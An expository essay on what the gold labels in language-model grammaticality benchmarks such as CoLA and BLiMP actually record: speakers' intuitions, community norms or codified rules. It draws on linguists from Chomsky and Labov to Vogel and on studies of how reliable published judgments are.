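# What the labels in grammaticality benchmarks record: official norms, linguists' judgments or speakers' intuitions

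## How a grammaticality benchmark works

A grammaticality benchmark is a set of sentences for testing whether a language model can distinguish well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones. A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words; chatbots run on such models. Each sentence has a gold label, usually "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the model's response counts as correct when it matches that label. Researchers have built such benchmarks for more than a hundred languages, and they treat a high score as evidence that a model has learned the grammar of the language.

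### Acceptability judgments

The method comes from linguistics. To find out how a language works, a linguist gives a speaker a sentence and asks whether it sounds like a possible sentence of that language. The speaker's answer is an acceptability judgment. In *Judgment Data*, a chapter on research methods, Schütze and Sprouse compare acceptability to brightness, loudness or pain. Acceptability is a perception that arises spontaneously. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they rely on what the speaker reports.

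Collections of recorded speech and writing cannot replace these reports. Even a very large collection may lack a sentence because nobody has had occasion to produce it, and may include slips that the speaker or writer would disown. Judgments let a linguist test sentences that people rarely or never produce, and they work for languages that have no text collections. Critics object that judging sentences is artificial because it makes people treat language as an object to evaluate. Schütze and Sprouse agree that speakers must attend to their own reactions, but reply that these reactions are systematic enough to support theories with falsifiable predictions.

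In print, linguists put an asterisk, or star, in front of an unacceptable sentence and leave an acceptable one unmarked:

- The cats annoy Tim.
- \*The cats annoys Tim.

The meaning of the star has drifted. Schütze (2019), in *The empirical base of linguistics*, first published in 1996, reports that the linguist Householder took both credit and blame for introducing it around 1958. By 1973 Householder had found at least three meanings in use. A star could mean that the author would never say the sentence, that the author had never come across one like it, or that other people say it but the author's own dialect has a different form.

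Question marks express doubt about a sentence, and "??" normally marks a worse one than "?". Few authors define them, but Andrews did in a 1990 report on an Icelandic questionnaire, which used a six-step scale: a tick for completely natural sentences, then ?, ??, ?\*, \* and \*\* for "horrible". Elsewhere a single "?" may mean that most speakers find a sentence marginal, or that some speakers accept it fully while others reject it. Schütze cites a paper on French in which "?" sometimes means only that the sentence sounds literary. A benchmark with only two labels can't record these distinctions.

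### Acceptability and grammaticality

Acceptability is how good a sentence seems to a speaker who judges it. Grammaticality is whether the sentence follows the rules of a grammar. Linguists often use the two words interchangeably, and many speak of "grammaticality judgments", a term Schütze and Sprouse consider misleading. Speakers have no conscious access to the grammar in their heads, so they can report only how a sentence strikes them, not whether it obeys that grammar.

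A sentence's grammaticality and acceptability usually match. *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences* (Leivada and Westergaard, 2020) collects cases where they differ, and the following table gives one example of each combination.

| | Speakers accept it | Speakers reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Grammatical** | John said to Mary that he likes doing linguistics. | Dogs dogs dog dog dogs. |
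| **Ungrammatical** | More people have been to Russia than I have. | To he likes that linguistics John Mary doing said. |

"Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish", which means that cats that dogs chase love fish. With "dog" as a verb meaning "follow", the sentence breaks no rule, but most readers can't understand it because of the repetition. The sentence about Russia has the opposite problem. It reads smoothly until the reader asks what is being compared. The first half sets up a count of people, but the second half gives no other group to count.

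Limits on memory can also make people miss an error. "The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack" is hard to follow but grammatical, because each of its three subjects has a verb. "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" is ungrammatical because it has three subjects but only two verbs. In experiments, people still tend to accept sentences like the second one, apparently because they lose track of the structure before they notice that a verb is missing.

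These examples raise a question that Leivada and Westergaard ask: if speakers' judgments are the main evidence for what the grammar is, how can anyone know that a sentence is ungrammatical when speakers accept it? *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), following earlier work by Lau and colleagues, notes that grammaticality is a theoretical property that nobody can observe. Linguists have to infer it by looking for rules that account for a large body of judgments, then attributing some of the leftover cases to memory, attention or meaning. They therefore need a theory to call a sentence ungrammatical, but only speakers who reject it to call it unacceptable.

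### Prescriptive and descriptive rules

Outside linguistics, "grammar" often means the rules of correct usage that people learn at school. A codified norm, or prescriptive norm, is a rule set by an authority such as an academy, a language office or a school grammar. A descriptive norm is a regularity that members of a speech community follow and expect each other to follow, whether or not anyone has written it down.

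The ban on ending an English sentence with a preposition is a codified norm with little support in usage. Merriam-Webster says the 17th-century grammarian Joshua Poole created it and the poet John Dryden made it popular when he complained in 1672 about Ben Jonson's style. Both men probably wanted English to be more like Latin, in which a sentence cannot end in a preposition. Usage guides have rejected the ban almost unanimously for about a century, but newspapers still get letters from readers who want it enforced.

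Obeying the ban on final prepositions can make a sentence sound worse. Language Log's *Final prepositions again* (2025), by the linguist Mark Liberman, discusses a speech in which the US senator Sheldon Whitehouse said "That is the prize on which we must keep our eyes". James Fallows, a former presidential speechwriter, remarked that listeners expect to hear "the prize we must keep our eyes on". Liberman calls the ban a "zombie rule". One reader replied that he much preferred the senator's version and that the other grated on him. Liberman attributed this to the reader having internalised the rule. If so, a rule learned from teachers can become part of people's immediate reactions, and asking speakers for their intuitions will not always filter it out.

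Speakers of mainstream American English reject "The cats annoys Tim" without needing a lesson on subject-verb agreement. School grammars also include the agreement rule, so the codified and descriptive norms coincide here, and a label of "unacceptable" could come from either. The two norms conflict over final prepositions, so a benchmark's builders have to choose between them. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) left violations of taught rules, such as "Prepositions are good to end sentences with", out of their Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), an English benchmark. They did so because people learn such rules through explicit teaching, so linguistic theory does not count them as part of a native speaker's grammatical knowledge.

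### Single sentences and minimal pairs

Benchmarks come in two main formats. The first is a set of single sentences, each with a binary label. CoLA, for example, has 10,657 of them. The second is a set of minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one small respect and only one is labelled acceptable. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs for English (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), includes the pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim".

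BLiMP covers 67 narrow contrasts, with 1,000 pairs for each. Linguists wrote a template for every contrast, and a script filled the templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. The script sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but the oddity affects both sentences in a pair equally, so it should not favour either. Builders of later benchmarks obtained their pairs in other ways. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) presents a Romanian benchmark with about ten handwritten pairs per construction. It reports that the Russian and Chinese benchmarks, RuBLiMP and SLING, were built by altering sentences from existing text collections, while the pairs in the Japanese benchmark, JBLiMP, come from the theoretical literature.

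The two formats correspond to two tasks given to people. In a yes/no task, they judge whether a sentence is acceptable, and in a forced-choice task, they choose the better of two sentences. Schütze and Sprouse consider forced choice more sensitive for detecting a difference, but it does not show how acceptable either sentence is overall, since both may be good or both bad. The yes/no task does place each sentence in a category, but speakers may draw the line between "yes" and "no" in different places, and that line need not match the boundary of the grammar, if the grammar has a sharp boundary at all. In a minimal pair, therefore, "acceptable" need only mean "better than the other sentence".

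### Three ways to test a model

One approach is to train a classifier, a small program that learns from labelled examples to classify a sentence as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" using the language model's internal representation of it. CoLA sets aside 8,551 sentences for this training. Warstadt and colleagues point out in the BLiMP paper that a good score may reflect what the classifier learned from the labels rather than what the language model already contained. The CoLA experiments partly address this concern, because classifiers learned much of what they could from as few as 300 examples. This suggests that the training mostly taught them to use grammatical information already present.

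A second approach needs no training on labels. The researcher multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to each word given the words before it. The product is the probability of the whole sentence, called the string probability. In a minimal pair, the model is correct if the acceptable sentence has the higher string probability. Single sentences are harder to score, because length and rare words also lower the probability and someone has to choose a cut-off. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports accuracy only for minimal pairs, and for single sentences it uses a measure that needs no cut-off.

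Researchers can also ask the model directly whether a sentence is acceptable. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the model answers "yes" or "no" on whether a sentence contains an error. Asking is often the only option with commercial models whose owners do not disclose probabilities. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods on the models of that time and found that direct answers were generally a poorer guide to the models' linguistic knowledge than probabilities. They concluded that a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the grammatical generalisation.

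### Accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. Accuracy works well for minimal pairs, since random guessing gives 50%. But single-sentence benchmarks often contain more acceptable than unacceptable sentences. In CoLA, 70.5% of the sentences are acceptable, so a model that labels every sentence acceptable gets 70.5% accuracy.

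Take a benchmark of 100 sentences, 70 acceptable and 30 unacceptable, and treat "acceptable" as the positive answer. Four counts describe any model's performance. True positives (TP) are acceptable sentences that the model accepts, and false negatives (FN) are acceptable sentences that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are unacceptable sentences that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are unacceptable sentences that it accepts. Together they form a confusion matrix. Here is the matrix for a model that answers "acceptable" every time:

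| | Model answers "acceptable" | Model answers "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold label: acceptable** | TP = 70 | FN = 0 |
| **Gold label: unacceptable** | FP = 30 | TN = 0 |

Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the total, so this model scores 70%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between the gold labels and the model's answers:

$$
\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}
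$$

MCC runs from -1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right, and 0 means no association. For the model above, the top of the fraction is 70 × 0 − 30 × 0 = 0. The bottom is also 0, because the model never answers "unacceptable" and so TN + FN = 0. The result is strictly undefined, but Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, justify setting it to 0 by replacing each empty cell with a tiny number and showing that MCC approaches 0 as that number shrinks.

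A second model that accepts 60 of the 70 acceptable sentences and rejects 15 of the 30 unacceptable ones has an accuracy of 75%, only five points higher than the first model's. Its MCC is (60 × 15 − 15 × 10) / √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25), or about 0.38. MCC separates the two models clearly because a high value requires good performance on both classes.

### The gold label

MCC corrects for an unbalanced benchmark but not for a doubtful label. If a model accepts "Prepositions are good to end sentences with", its answer counts as a true positive when the gold label follows ordinary usage and as a false positive when the label follows Dryden.

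Some labels are also doubtful where no schoolbook rule is involved. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) calls the label the weak point of the minimal-pair method and re-examines 348 BLiMP pairs, each already judged by about 20 people. In 19 of them, at most half of the judges had chosen the sentence that BLiMP labels acceptable. For one of these pairs, "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", the judges split evenly, although BLiMP counts only "pleasant" as correct. Tang and Qu caution that such a pair is not necessarily faulty, since dialect, the task or the graded nature of acceptability may explain the votes. But a model that prefers "apt" loses credit for a choice that half of the human judges also made, so the meaning of its score depends on what the label records.

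## Three things a label could record

A label of "unacceptable" can mean that a sentence conflicts with the grammar in a speaker's head, or that it breaks either a descriptive norm of some community or a codified norm. Linguists have argued for more than a century over whether a language belongs to the individual or to the community. Few would call the codified norm the subject of linguistics, but teachers and editors usually have it in mind when they call a sentence incorrect.

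### The individual's knowledge

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known case for the individual in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations. Real speech is full of false starts, slips and changes of plan, so a recording gives only an indirect picture of competence. Chomsky therefore starts from an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly, lives in a completely homogeneous community and never gets distracted or runs short of memory. In his view, the linguist's job is to work out the rules this speaker has mastered.

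Speakers may be wrong about their own language. Chomsky draws a comparison with vision, where a theory explains what people see rather than what they say they see, although their reports can be compelling evidence. On this view, a gold label is a conclusion about speakers' competence and can contradict their judgments. One of Chomsky's examples is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". Most people would avoid it, but it follows the same rules as more natural sentences, so Chomsky ranks it low in acceptability and high in grammaticality.

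The strength of this position is that it explains how people can judge sentences that nobody has said before. A community has had no chance to form an expectation about such a sentence, and no school grammar mentions it, but a speaker who has mastered a system of rules can apply those rules to any sentence.

Chomsky concedes that linguists have very few reliable procedures for finding out what a speaker knows, and adds that any new procedure would have to match speakers' intuitions in clear cases. He thinks there are so many clear cases that linguistics lacks good theories rather than data, but having many clear cases is little help in judging an unclear one. According to Schütze, sceptics also worry that linguists may be writing "grammars of intuition" with little connection to the competence behind everyday speech.

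When two linguists disagree about a sentence, each can say that the judgment holds for their own dialect. The sociolinguist William Labov (1996), in *When Intuitions Fail*, describes tests of one such claim. Most people take "All the boys didn't leave" to mean that some boys stayed, but a minority take it to mean that every boy stayed. A linguist had proposed in 1970 that the two groups had different grammars. But when researchers used other methods, more and more speakers recognised both meanings. One experimenter gave 24 people a puzzle about shapes that made sense only on the minority reading, and 23 of them answered it that way. Labov concludes that everyone had the same grammar, and says that none of the personal dialects examined up to then had proved stable. If so, a single answer from a speaker can be a poor guide even to what that speaker knows.

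Schooling is another source of error. In *Grammatical taboos*, Ralf Vogel (2019) points out that participants in experiments on German have usually had more than ten years of school training in the standard language. He considers it naive to expect pure native intuition from them.

### The norm of a community

Ferdinand de Saussure, whose lectures helped to found modern linguistics, held that language exists outside the individual. In a passage Vogel quotes, he says that no one can create or change the language system alone, because it exists through "a kind of contract agreed between the members of a community". On this view, a label would record what the contract allows.

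Labov reached a similar view by studying recorded speech. In *Some Observations on the Foundation of Linguistics*, an unpublished paper from 1987, he argues that an individual's speech makes sense only against the background of the community. Speakers vary in regular ways that follow social factors, but even in cities of a million or more people, the basic categories and rules are almost constant across class, sex and age.

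Labov's most striking evidence concerns the word "anymore". Most English speakers use it only in negative sentences and questions, but white Philadelphians of every class also use it in positive sentences to mean roughly "nowadays", as in "Cars are sure expensive anymore". In 1973 and 1974 Labov and his colleagues found 12 people who used this form freely but rejected it completely when asked. One of them, a 58-year-old builder, was so convincing that Labov accepted his answers as a true description of his grammar. Two weeks later someone overheard him ask a plumber, "Do you know what's a lousy show anymore?" Labov concludes that where usage is more consistent than people's judgments, a valid description should follow the usage.

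The Finnish linguist Esa Itkonen also treats language as social, but argues from philosophy. *The Central Role of Normativity in Language and in Linguistics* (2008) starts from Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. If one person invents a word and a rule for using it, they can check a new use only against the same memory that produced it. Whatever seems right to them will then be right, so they can't break the rule, and it isn't really a rule. Other people's memories and intuitions are fallible too, but they make a real check possible.

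Itkonen concludes that correctness is a matter of common knowledge. "John is easy to please" is correct English because speakers know that it is, know that other speakers know it, and know that those others know that they know it. Money works the same way, since it would be only metal and paper if people stopped recognising it as money. Intuition is one person's knowledge of these shared norms. Itkonen and Chomsky can therefore accept the same judgment as evidence, though Chomsky treats it as a clue to a mental system and Itkonen as knowledge of a social fact.

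Itkonen also separates norms from regularities. A single white raven would refute the claim that all ravens are black, but someone who says "Man the came in" has made a mistake and hasn't refuted the rule that "the" comes before its noun. Counting what people say is therefore not enough to establish a norm.

Itkonen therefore disagrees with Labov about evidence. In a 2005 article, Itkonen observes that Labov applied a set of editing rules to his recordings before reporting that fewer than two percent of the sentences were truly ungrammatical. Itkonen argues that to do this, Labov already had to know which sentences were correct, and that he could know it only by intuition. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the Philadelphians' answers about "anymore" were reliable. Itkonen himself holds that intuition is enough only in clear cases, and that linguists need observation and statistics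 where usage varies or is changing, so in practice he and Labov are closer than their theories suggest.

The harder problem for a community norm is deciding which community to use. African American Vernacular English has a stressed form of "been", which linguists write as BIN. "She BIN married" means that she married long ago and is still married. When the linguist John Rickford asked Black adults in West Philadelphia in the 1970s whether such a woman was married now, they said yes in 85% of cases, compared with 37% for white respondents. In a 1984 survey, mostly of students at the University of Pennsylvania, Black students said yes only slightly more often than white students who had little contact with Black speakers, according to Labov. White students with a lot of contact said yes more often than the Black students. Labov's explanation is that close contact with general American English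 had overlaid the Black students' own intuitions. A benchmark builder who recruited only native speakers from the right community could still collect labels that reflect another community's norm.

An individualist can also deny that community norms are linguistic at all. *Linguistic Normativity, Idiolectic vs. Social*, a 2013 post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of someone who grew up in the English Midlands saying "Oim gooing out". Colleagues at an Oxford college meeting would laugh at this pronunciation today, but it was right in the speaker's own variety. The post concludes that the pressure to speak like one's colleagues comes from norms of social cooperation. That seems plausible for an accent but less convincing for the order of "the" and "man", because a speaker who got that order wrong would have trouble being understood anywhere.

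### Devitt's linguistic reality

The philosopher Michael Devitt rejects the assumption that a grammar must describe something in the mind. In *Linguistics is not Psychology*, Devitt (2003) argues that a grammar is a theory of sentences, which differ from the ability to produce them as horseshoes differ from a blacksmith's skill. A theory of horseshoes would describe their iron, shape and nail holes, while a theory of the skill would describe a state of the blacksmith's mind or body.

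In chess, a bishop may move only diagonally, and any competent player's moves conform to that rule, but the player need not think about the rule when choosing a move. Devitt says that the player's mental processes must "respect" the rules, meaning that they must produce legal moves, whether or not the rules themselves are part of those processes. Knowing the rules of a behavior therefore doesn't tell us which processes produce it. For example, a honeybee returning to the hive performs a dance whose angle to the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, as seen from the hive. Scientists worked out this code long ago, but when Devitt was writing they still did not know how the bee produces the dance.

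If Devitt is right, a gold label records a fact about a sentence and requires no theory of anyone's mind. A model whose answers match the labels would respect the rules, but we still wouldn't know how it does so. Devitt gives speakers' intuitions a modest role. Linguists use them to make a first selection of sentences to study, then revise that selection as their theory improves, accepting some strings that had seemed too hard to understand and perhaps rejecting others that had seemed fine. His later book *Ignorance of Language* (2006) goes further, arguing that intuitions are not the main evidence for grammars, according to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's.

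Devitt's view is hard to place among the three meanings of a label because a sentence can be the output of one person's competence or of a whole community's. In his reply to two critics in *Linguistic Luck*, Devitt (2023) writes about the rules of a language that a community shares, which brings his view close to Saussure's. Vogel agrees with Devitt that linguistics studies a linguistic reality, provided that this reality is social.

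### The codified norm

A codified norm is public and has a date, so a benchmark builder doesn't need to recruit speakers or settle disputes between them. According to Vogel, the demand that Germans should not write as they talk helped to establish a written language that people from different dialect regions could all understand. Someone who runs a job application through a writing aid wants to know what a strict reader would object to, and a test of formal written German should follow its norms. Some datasets from Quebec take labels of this kind from a language authority.

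The drawback is that an authority can forbid what most people say, and can change its rules when usage has not changed. For centuries, German has had a double perfect, which uses two forms of the auxiliary "have", as in "Als Peter kam, hat Max bereits gewonnen gehabt" ("When Peter came, Max had already won"). The 2009 edition of the Duden grammar, a leading reference work, called it incorrect in standard written German, but the 2016 edition dropped the restriction. A benchmark based on the earlier edition would penalise a model for an answer that the later edition supports.

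German speakers can also use the verb "tun" ("do") as an auxiliary, as in "Maria tat ein Buch lesen", literally "Maria did a book read". Vogel summarises historical research by Nils Langer and Winifred Davies on how this came to be considered bad German. Grammars before 1640 did not object to it. Writers on poetry then banned it from verse, and later grammarians extended the ban to formal prose and, from about 1740, described it as lower-class speech. Duden now allows it only when the main verb comes first in the sentence. This history is better evidence of social prestige than of what German speakers are able to say.

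Codified norms can still affect the other two. Vogel notes that most historians of standard languages think prescription helped shape those languages. A rule that enough people learn and obey can become a descriptive norm. It can also become part of a speaker's intuitions, as with the rule against final prepositions.

### Empirical grammaticality and the paradox of taboos

Vogel proposes a way to measure what a community accepts. The empirical grammaticality of an expression *E* in a language *L* is the probability that a speaker of *L* judges *E* to be a possible expression of *L*:

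$$
p(E, L) = P(\text{a speaker of } L \text{ judges } E \text{ to be possible in } L)
$$

If 80 speakers out of a random sample of 100 judge a sentence possible, its estimated empirical grammaticality is 0.8. Vogel suggests treating sentences with values of 0.9 or above as fully grammatical and those with values of 0.1 or below as ungrammatical, with degrees of oddness in between. He defines grammaticality this way partly for statistical reasons. An experiment samples speakers from a population, so its results are facts about the population, and no method leads reliably from one speaker to the whole language.

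Despite its name, the quantity measures acceptability, because it counts speakers' responses. Chomsky would regard it as a test that still has to be shown to match speakers' knowledge. Itkonen objects more sharply to any attempt to derive the concept of a correct sentence from experiments. Finding that a man is 185 centimetres tall does not explain what a centimetre is, and likewise people need the concept of correctness before they can answer the experimenter's question. Vogel can accept this and still say that the votes show which sentences people consider correct.

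A single number can hide a split among speakers. Vogel describes a yes/no experiment by Markus Bader and Tanja Schmid on sentences with auxiliary "tun" and the object at the front. The participants fell into two groups, one accepting the sentences 89% of the time on average and the other 15%, so an overall average would describe neither group. The result also depends on the question asked. In Vogel's own experiment, participants rated such constructions higher when asked about possibility than when asked about norms.

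Vogel calls constructions like auxiliary "tun" grammatical taboos. They occur regularly in informal speech, but speakers regard them as bad language, at least in formal writing. They lead to what he calls the paradox of grammatical taboos:

- A taboo can apply only to a construction that exists, so the construction must be part of the language.
- Speakers who respect the taboo believe that the construction does not belong to the language.

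Teachers don't need to forbid "Man the came in", because nobody is tempted to say it, so a ban on a construction is some evidence that people use it. Vogel also cites a brain-imaging study in which language purists read sentences that broke a norm. Their brain activity resembled the usual response to grammatical sentences, plus a component that researchers associate with repairing an error. The purists seem to have processed the sentences as part of their language while objecting to them.

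Because of the paradox, an "unacceptable" label in a benchmark can stand for two opposite facts about usage. Speakers may reject a sentence because their language doesn't allow it, or because people use it so readily that someone banned it, and a binary label doesn't distinguish the two.

### When an expert overrules a divided community

Suppose half of German speakers accept a sentence, half reject it, and a linguist labels it ungrammatical. Vogel argues that where a community disagrees, the linguist's judgment is just one more opinion. Insisting that it counts for more because an expert holds it amounts to prescriptivism, which modern linguists reject. He adds that linguists can do this without noticing if they overlook the social causes of their own reactions.

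The linguist can reply that a label need not follow the majority of speakers. Speakers tend to accept the sentence about the doctor, the nurse and the hospital, but anyone who counts the verbs can confirm that one is missing. In Philadelphia, speakers rejected positive "anymore", but a linguist with recordings could show that they used it. Overruling them was the opposite of prescriptivism, since it accepted a form that they used but rejected. Labov also thinks that linguists are generally less influenced by literary norms than other people are, although their theories bias them more.

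The strength of this reply depends on the evidence behind the label. Under one rule, "want to" can contract to "wanna" in "Who do they wanna visit?" but not in "\*Who do they wanna visit Paris?", where "who" refers to the visitor. For years syntacticians relied on their own judgments of such sentences. Karins and Nagy, whose experiment Labov reports, tested the rule without asking for judgments. Listeners heard a story in which a mailman and an old lady fight over some money while a policewoman and a strong man stand nearby. The story ended with either "Which one would you want to help?" or "Which one would you wanna help?" The question could be about who should receive help or who should give it, but the rule excludes the second meaning with "wanna".

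Of the 39 people who heard "want to", 82% took the question to be about who should give help. Of the 77 who heard "wanna", only 35% did. The syntacticians were right that contraction makes this meaning harder to get. But about a third of those who heard "wanna" still got it, and the researchers also collected examples from real speech, including President George Bush's "You'll have to decide who you wanna lead this country" in 1992. The experiment supports the label "worse" more clearly than the label "ungrammatical".

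Labov proposes two rules for disputed sentences that would resolve much of Vogel's complaint. If people disagree, the judgments of those who know the theoretical issue should not count as evidence. Anyone who attributes the disagreement to dialect should show that each judgment is consistent within some part of the community, or give up the claim. A linguist who has done this work can reasonably overrule a majority, but one who has only a personal intuition has no good answer to that complaint.

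### Four sentences

The table applies each kind of norm to four sentences. The last, the senator's sentence that avoids a final preposition, is an example of what Vogel calls a grammatical zombie, a form that the written norm requires but informal speech may lack.

| Sentence | Individual's knowledge | Community norm | Codified norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement error:** You am upset. | Unacceptable for speakers of mainstream English | Unacceptable in mainstream English | Unacceptable |
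| **Stigmatised construction:** Maria tat ein Buch lesen. | Probably acceptable for many speakers, including some who reject it when asked | Acceptable in informal speech | Unacceptable |
| **Regional form:** Cars are sure expensive anymore. | Acceptable for a speaker who uses the form, even one who denies it | Acceptable in Philadelphia, unacceptable where nobody uses it | Unacceptable if the authority excludes regional forms |
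| **Form required by a codified norm:** That is the prize on which we must keep our eyes. | Acceptable | Acceptable, but formal | Acceptable, and required where the ban on final prepositions applies |

"You am upset" gets the same label in every column, so a benchmark of such errors would give much the same score whichever norm its builders intended. The German sentence gets a different label under the codified norm than in the other two columns. For the "anymore" sentence, the individual and community labels depend on which speaker is chosen, so a builder who labels it without naming a community has in effect picked one.

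The senator's sentence is acceptable under all three norms, which give different results only when it is paired with "That is the prize we must keep our eyes on". The senator's version is better under the old school rule and worse in ordinary usage, and individual speakers differ. Vogel objects to using such comparisons to test grammaticality, because a sentence can't be grammatical next to one neighbour and ungrammatical next to another. But a minimal-pair benchmark has to label one of the two "unacceptable", even though English speakers can use both.

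## Labels taken from linguists' publications

Linguists have published starred and unstarred sentences for decades, so a benchmark builder can collect thousands of labels without questioning speakers. Warstadt and colleagues set the pattern for this approach with CoLA, taking its 10,657 sentences from 23 publications on English. These date from 1967 to 2013 and range from undergraduate textbooks to research papers. A syntax textbook, a reference work on verbs and a 1967 dissertation on how question words move together supply about 42% of the sentences.

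### Building CoLA

Native speakers rarely write unacceptable sentences, so benchmark builders have to find or make them. Earlier projects deleted or inserted words in real sentences, or machine-translated them into another language and back. Warstadt and colleagues preferred linguists' examples because they already have labels and are written to support an argument. An unacceptable example therefore tends to differ little from an acceptable one and to have a single identifiable fault.

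The gold label is the original author's judgment wherever possible. All acceptable sentences could stay, but Warstadt and colleagues removed four kinds of unacceptable sentence by hand:

| Excluded kind | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic anomaly | Bill fell off the ladder in an hour. | It is odd because of what people know about the world, not because of grammar. |
| Unavailable meaning | He loves John. (meaning that John loves himself) | The sentence is fine with another meaning, and a classifier can't be told which one to consider. |
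| Violation of a prescriptive rule | Prepositions are good to end sentences with. | People learn such rules through explicit teaching. |
| Made-up word | This train is arrivable. | Most models of the time had a fixed vocabulary that lacked such words. |

The second and fourth exclusions are technical, while the other two reflect a view of what grammar is. The exclusions apply only to unacceptable sentences, so sentences that linguists accept and schoolbooks reject remain in CoLA, labeled acceptable. For example, the paper's first acceptable sentence, "What did Betsy paint a picture of?", ends in a preposition.

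Vogel criticises the wider habit of leaving stigmatised constructions out of experiments, because researchers who do so accept the prescriptive rule without testing it and risk a distorted picture of the language. The objection is weaker against CoLA, whose builders wanted to keep school rules from affecting the labels. But a benchmark without these constructions can't be used to test whether a model has learned to reject sentences that people regularly use.

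Fewer than 3% of the examples had a mark other than a plain star. Warstadt and colleagues dropped those marked "?" or "#" and labelled those marked "??" or "\*?" unacceptable.

The editors also changed some sentences. "Betsy buttered (\*at) the toast" became two sentences, one with "at" and one without. "That new handle unscrews easily" became "That new handle detaches easily", because "unscrews" was not among the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of British English. The fragment "\*The Bill's book" became "\*The Bill's book has a red cover". The editors tried to preserve each linguist's point, but the linguists never judged the new sentences, so their labels are partly the editors' inference.

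### Five linguists check the labels

To see whether other people would reproduce the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers of English, judge 200 of the sentences as acceptable or unacceptable.

| Comparison | Agreement | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Individual students with CoLA's labels, on average | 86.1% | 0.697 |
| Majority of the five with CoLA's labels | 87% | 0.713 |
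| Individual students with their own majority, on average | 93% | 0.852 |

The majority therefore contradicted 26 of the 200 labels, or 13%. If that rate holds for the whole corpus, a majority of these students would contradict about 1,400 labels. This estimate is rough, both because sampling error alone could put the rate anywhere from about 8% to 18% and because the paper's table of results gives 87% agreement for one half of the sentences and 91% for the other, which would average 89% rather than the overall 87%.

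Warstadt and colleagues attribute two of the 13 percentage points to scanning errors. They estimate that the software that turned the printed pages into text misread a sentence or lost its star in 1–2% of cases. They attribute the other eleven points to missing context or to differences between the author's dialect and the students', but don't say how much each contributed. The eleven points are what remained after subtracting the scanning errors.

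The students agreed with one another more often than with the labels. If careless answers had caused most of the disagreement, the two rates should have been about the same. Part of the difference is automatic, because each student's vote helps to form the majority, but it still suggests that some labels depart from a judgment the students shared. A dialect difference could produce this pattern. Labov's rule for disputed sentences would require evidence that some group of speakers consistently judges as the author did, and the check did not include a search for such a group.

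The five students may also have agreed with the labels more than other speakers would, since they had probably studied some of the same constructions and perhaps the same textbooks. The division of the 13% also leaves out the possibility that some authors misjudged their own examples. Warstadt and colleagues mention the long dispute over this question but do not take a side.

### The dispute over linguists' own judgments

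According to Gibson and Fedorenko (2010), in *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, the typical evidence in a syntax paper is a single sentence judged by the paper's author, perhaps after a quick poll of colleagues. With so few examples, a contrast may come from the particular words rather than the construction, but Gibson and Fedorenko worry more about bias. Researchers who hope for a certain result may dismiss a contrary judgment as coming from someone who is not quite a native speaker or who speaks another dialect. Colleagues who know the hypothesis may use it to decide difficult cases, and people who want to please the researcher may pick up on the answer the researcher hopes for.

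Gibson and Fedorenko's main example is the claim that "What did who buy where?" sounds better than "What did who buy?". Several theories explained this contrast or built on it, but experiments did not find it. Gibson and Fedorenko concluded that linguists should test their claims on many sentences and on people who don't know the hypothesis.

Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff, replying to Gibson and Fedorenko in the same issue, accepted that judgments are open to bias but thought that requiring an experiment for every judgment would cripple linguistics, especially research on languages whose speakers are hard to reach. They compared a clear judgment to an optical illusion, which convinces people as soon as they look at it. They also argued that the experiment on questions should have included, as a control, phrases such as "what who carried last week", which they found worse than "what who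 carried when". They relied on their own judgment for this comparison but agreed that a rating study might help to confirm it.

Each side could cite examples that suited it. To find out how often published judgments fail, someone had to test a random sample.

### Testing a random sample

Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, took their sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of theoretical linguistics. They estimated that its issues from 2001 to 2010 contained about 3,635 distinct judgments of English. Just under half were plain acceptability judgments, and the rest mostly concerned what a sentence could mean or needed special materials. They sampled 150 sentences marked with a star or question mark from the plain judgments and paired each with a better counterpart. Of the counterparts, 119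 came from the original articles, and the researchers wrote the other 31. They then made eight versions of every pair with different words, so that the results would not depend on single examples.

Sprouse and colleagues recruited 936 participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A third chose the better sentence in each pair (the forced-choice task), a third rated sentences from 1 to 7, and a third rated them against a reference sentence. The share of contrasts that matched the published judgments ranged from 85% to 99%, depending on the task and the statistical test. Sprouse and colleagues prefer the forced-choice figure of 95%, with a margin of error of just over five points.

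Eight pairs failed on that measure. In one of them, "There is likely a man to appear" was starred in the journal and "There is likely to appear a man" was accepted, but participants preferred the starred sentence in all three tasks. Sprouse and colleagues do not conclude that the linguist was wrong, because people reading without the intended intonation may have misunderstood the sentences. Agreement between linguists and participants is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both could be misled.

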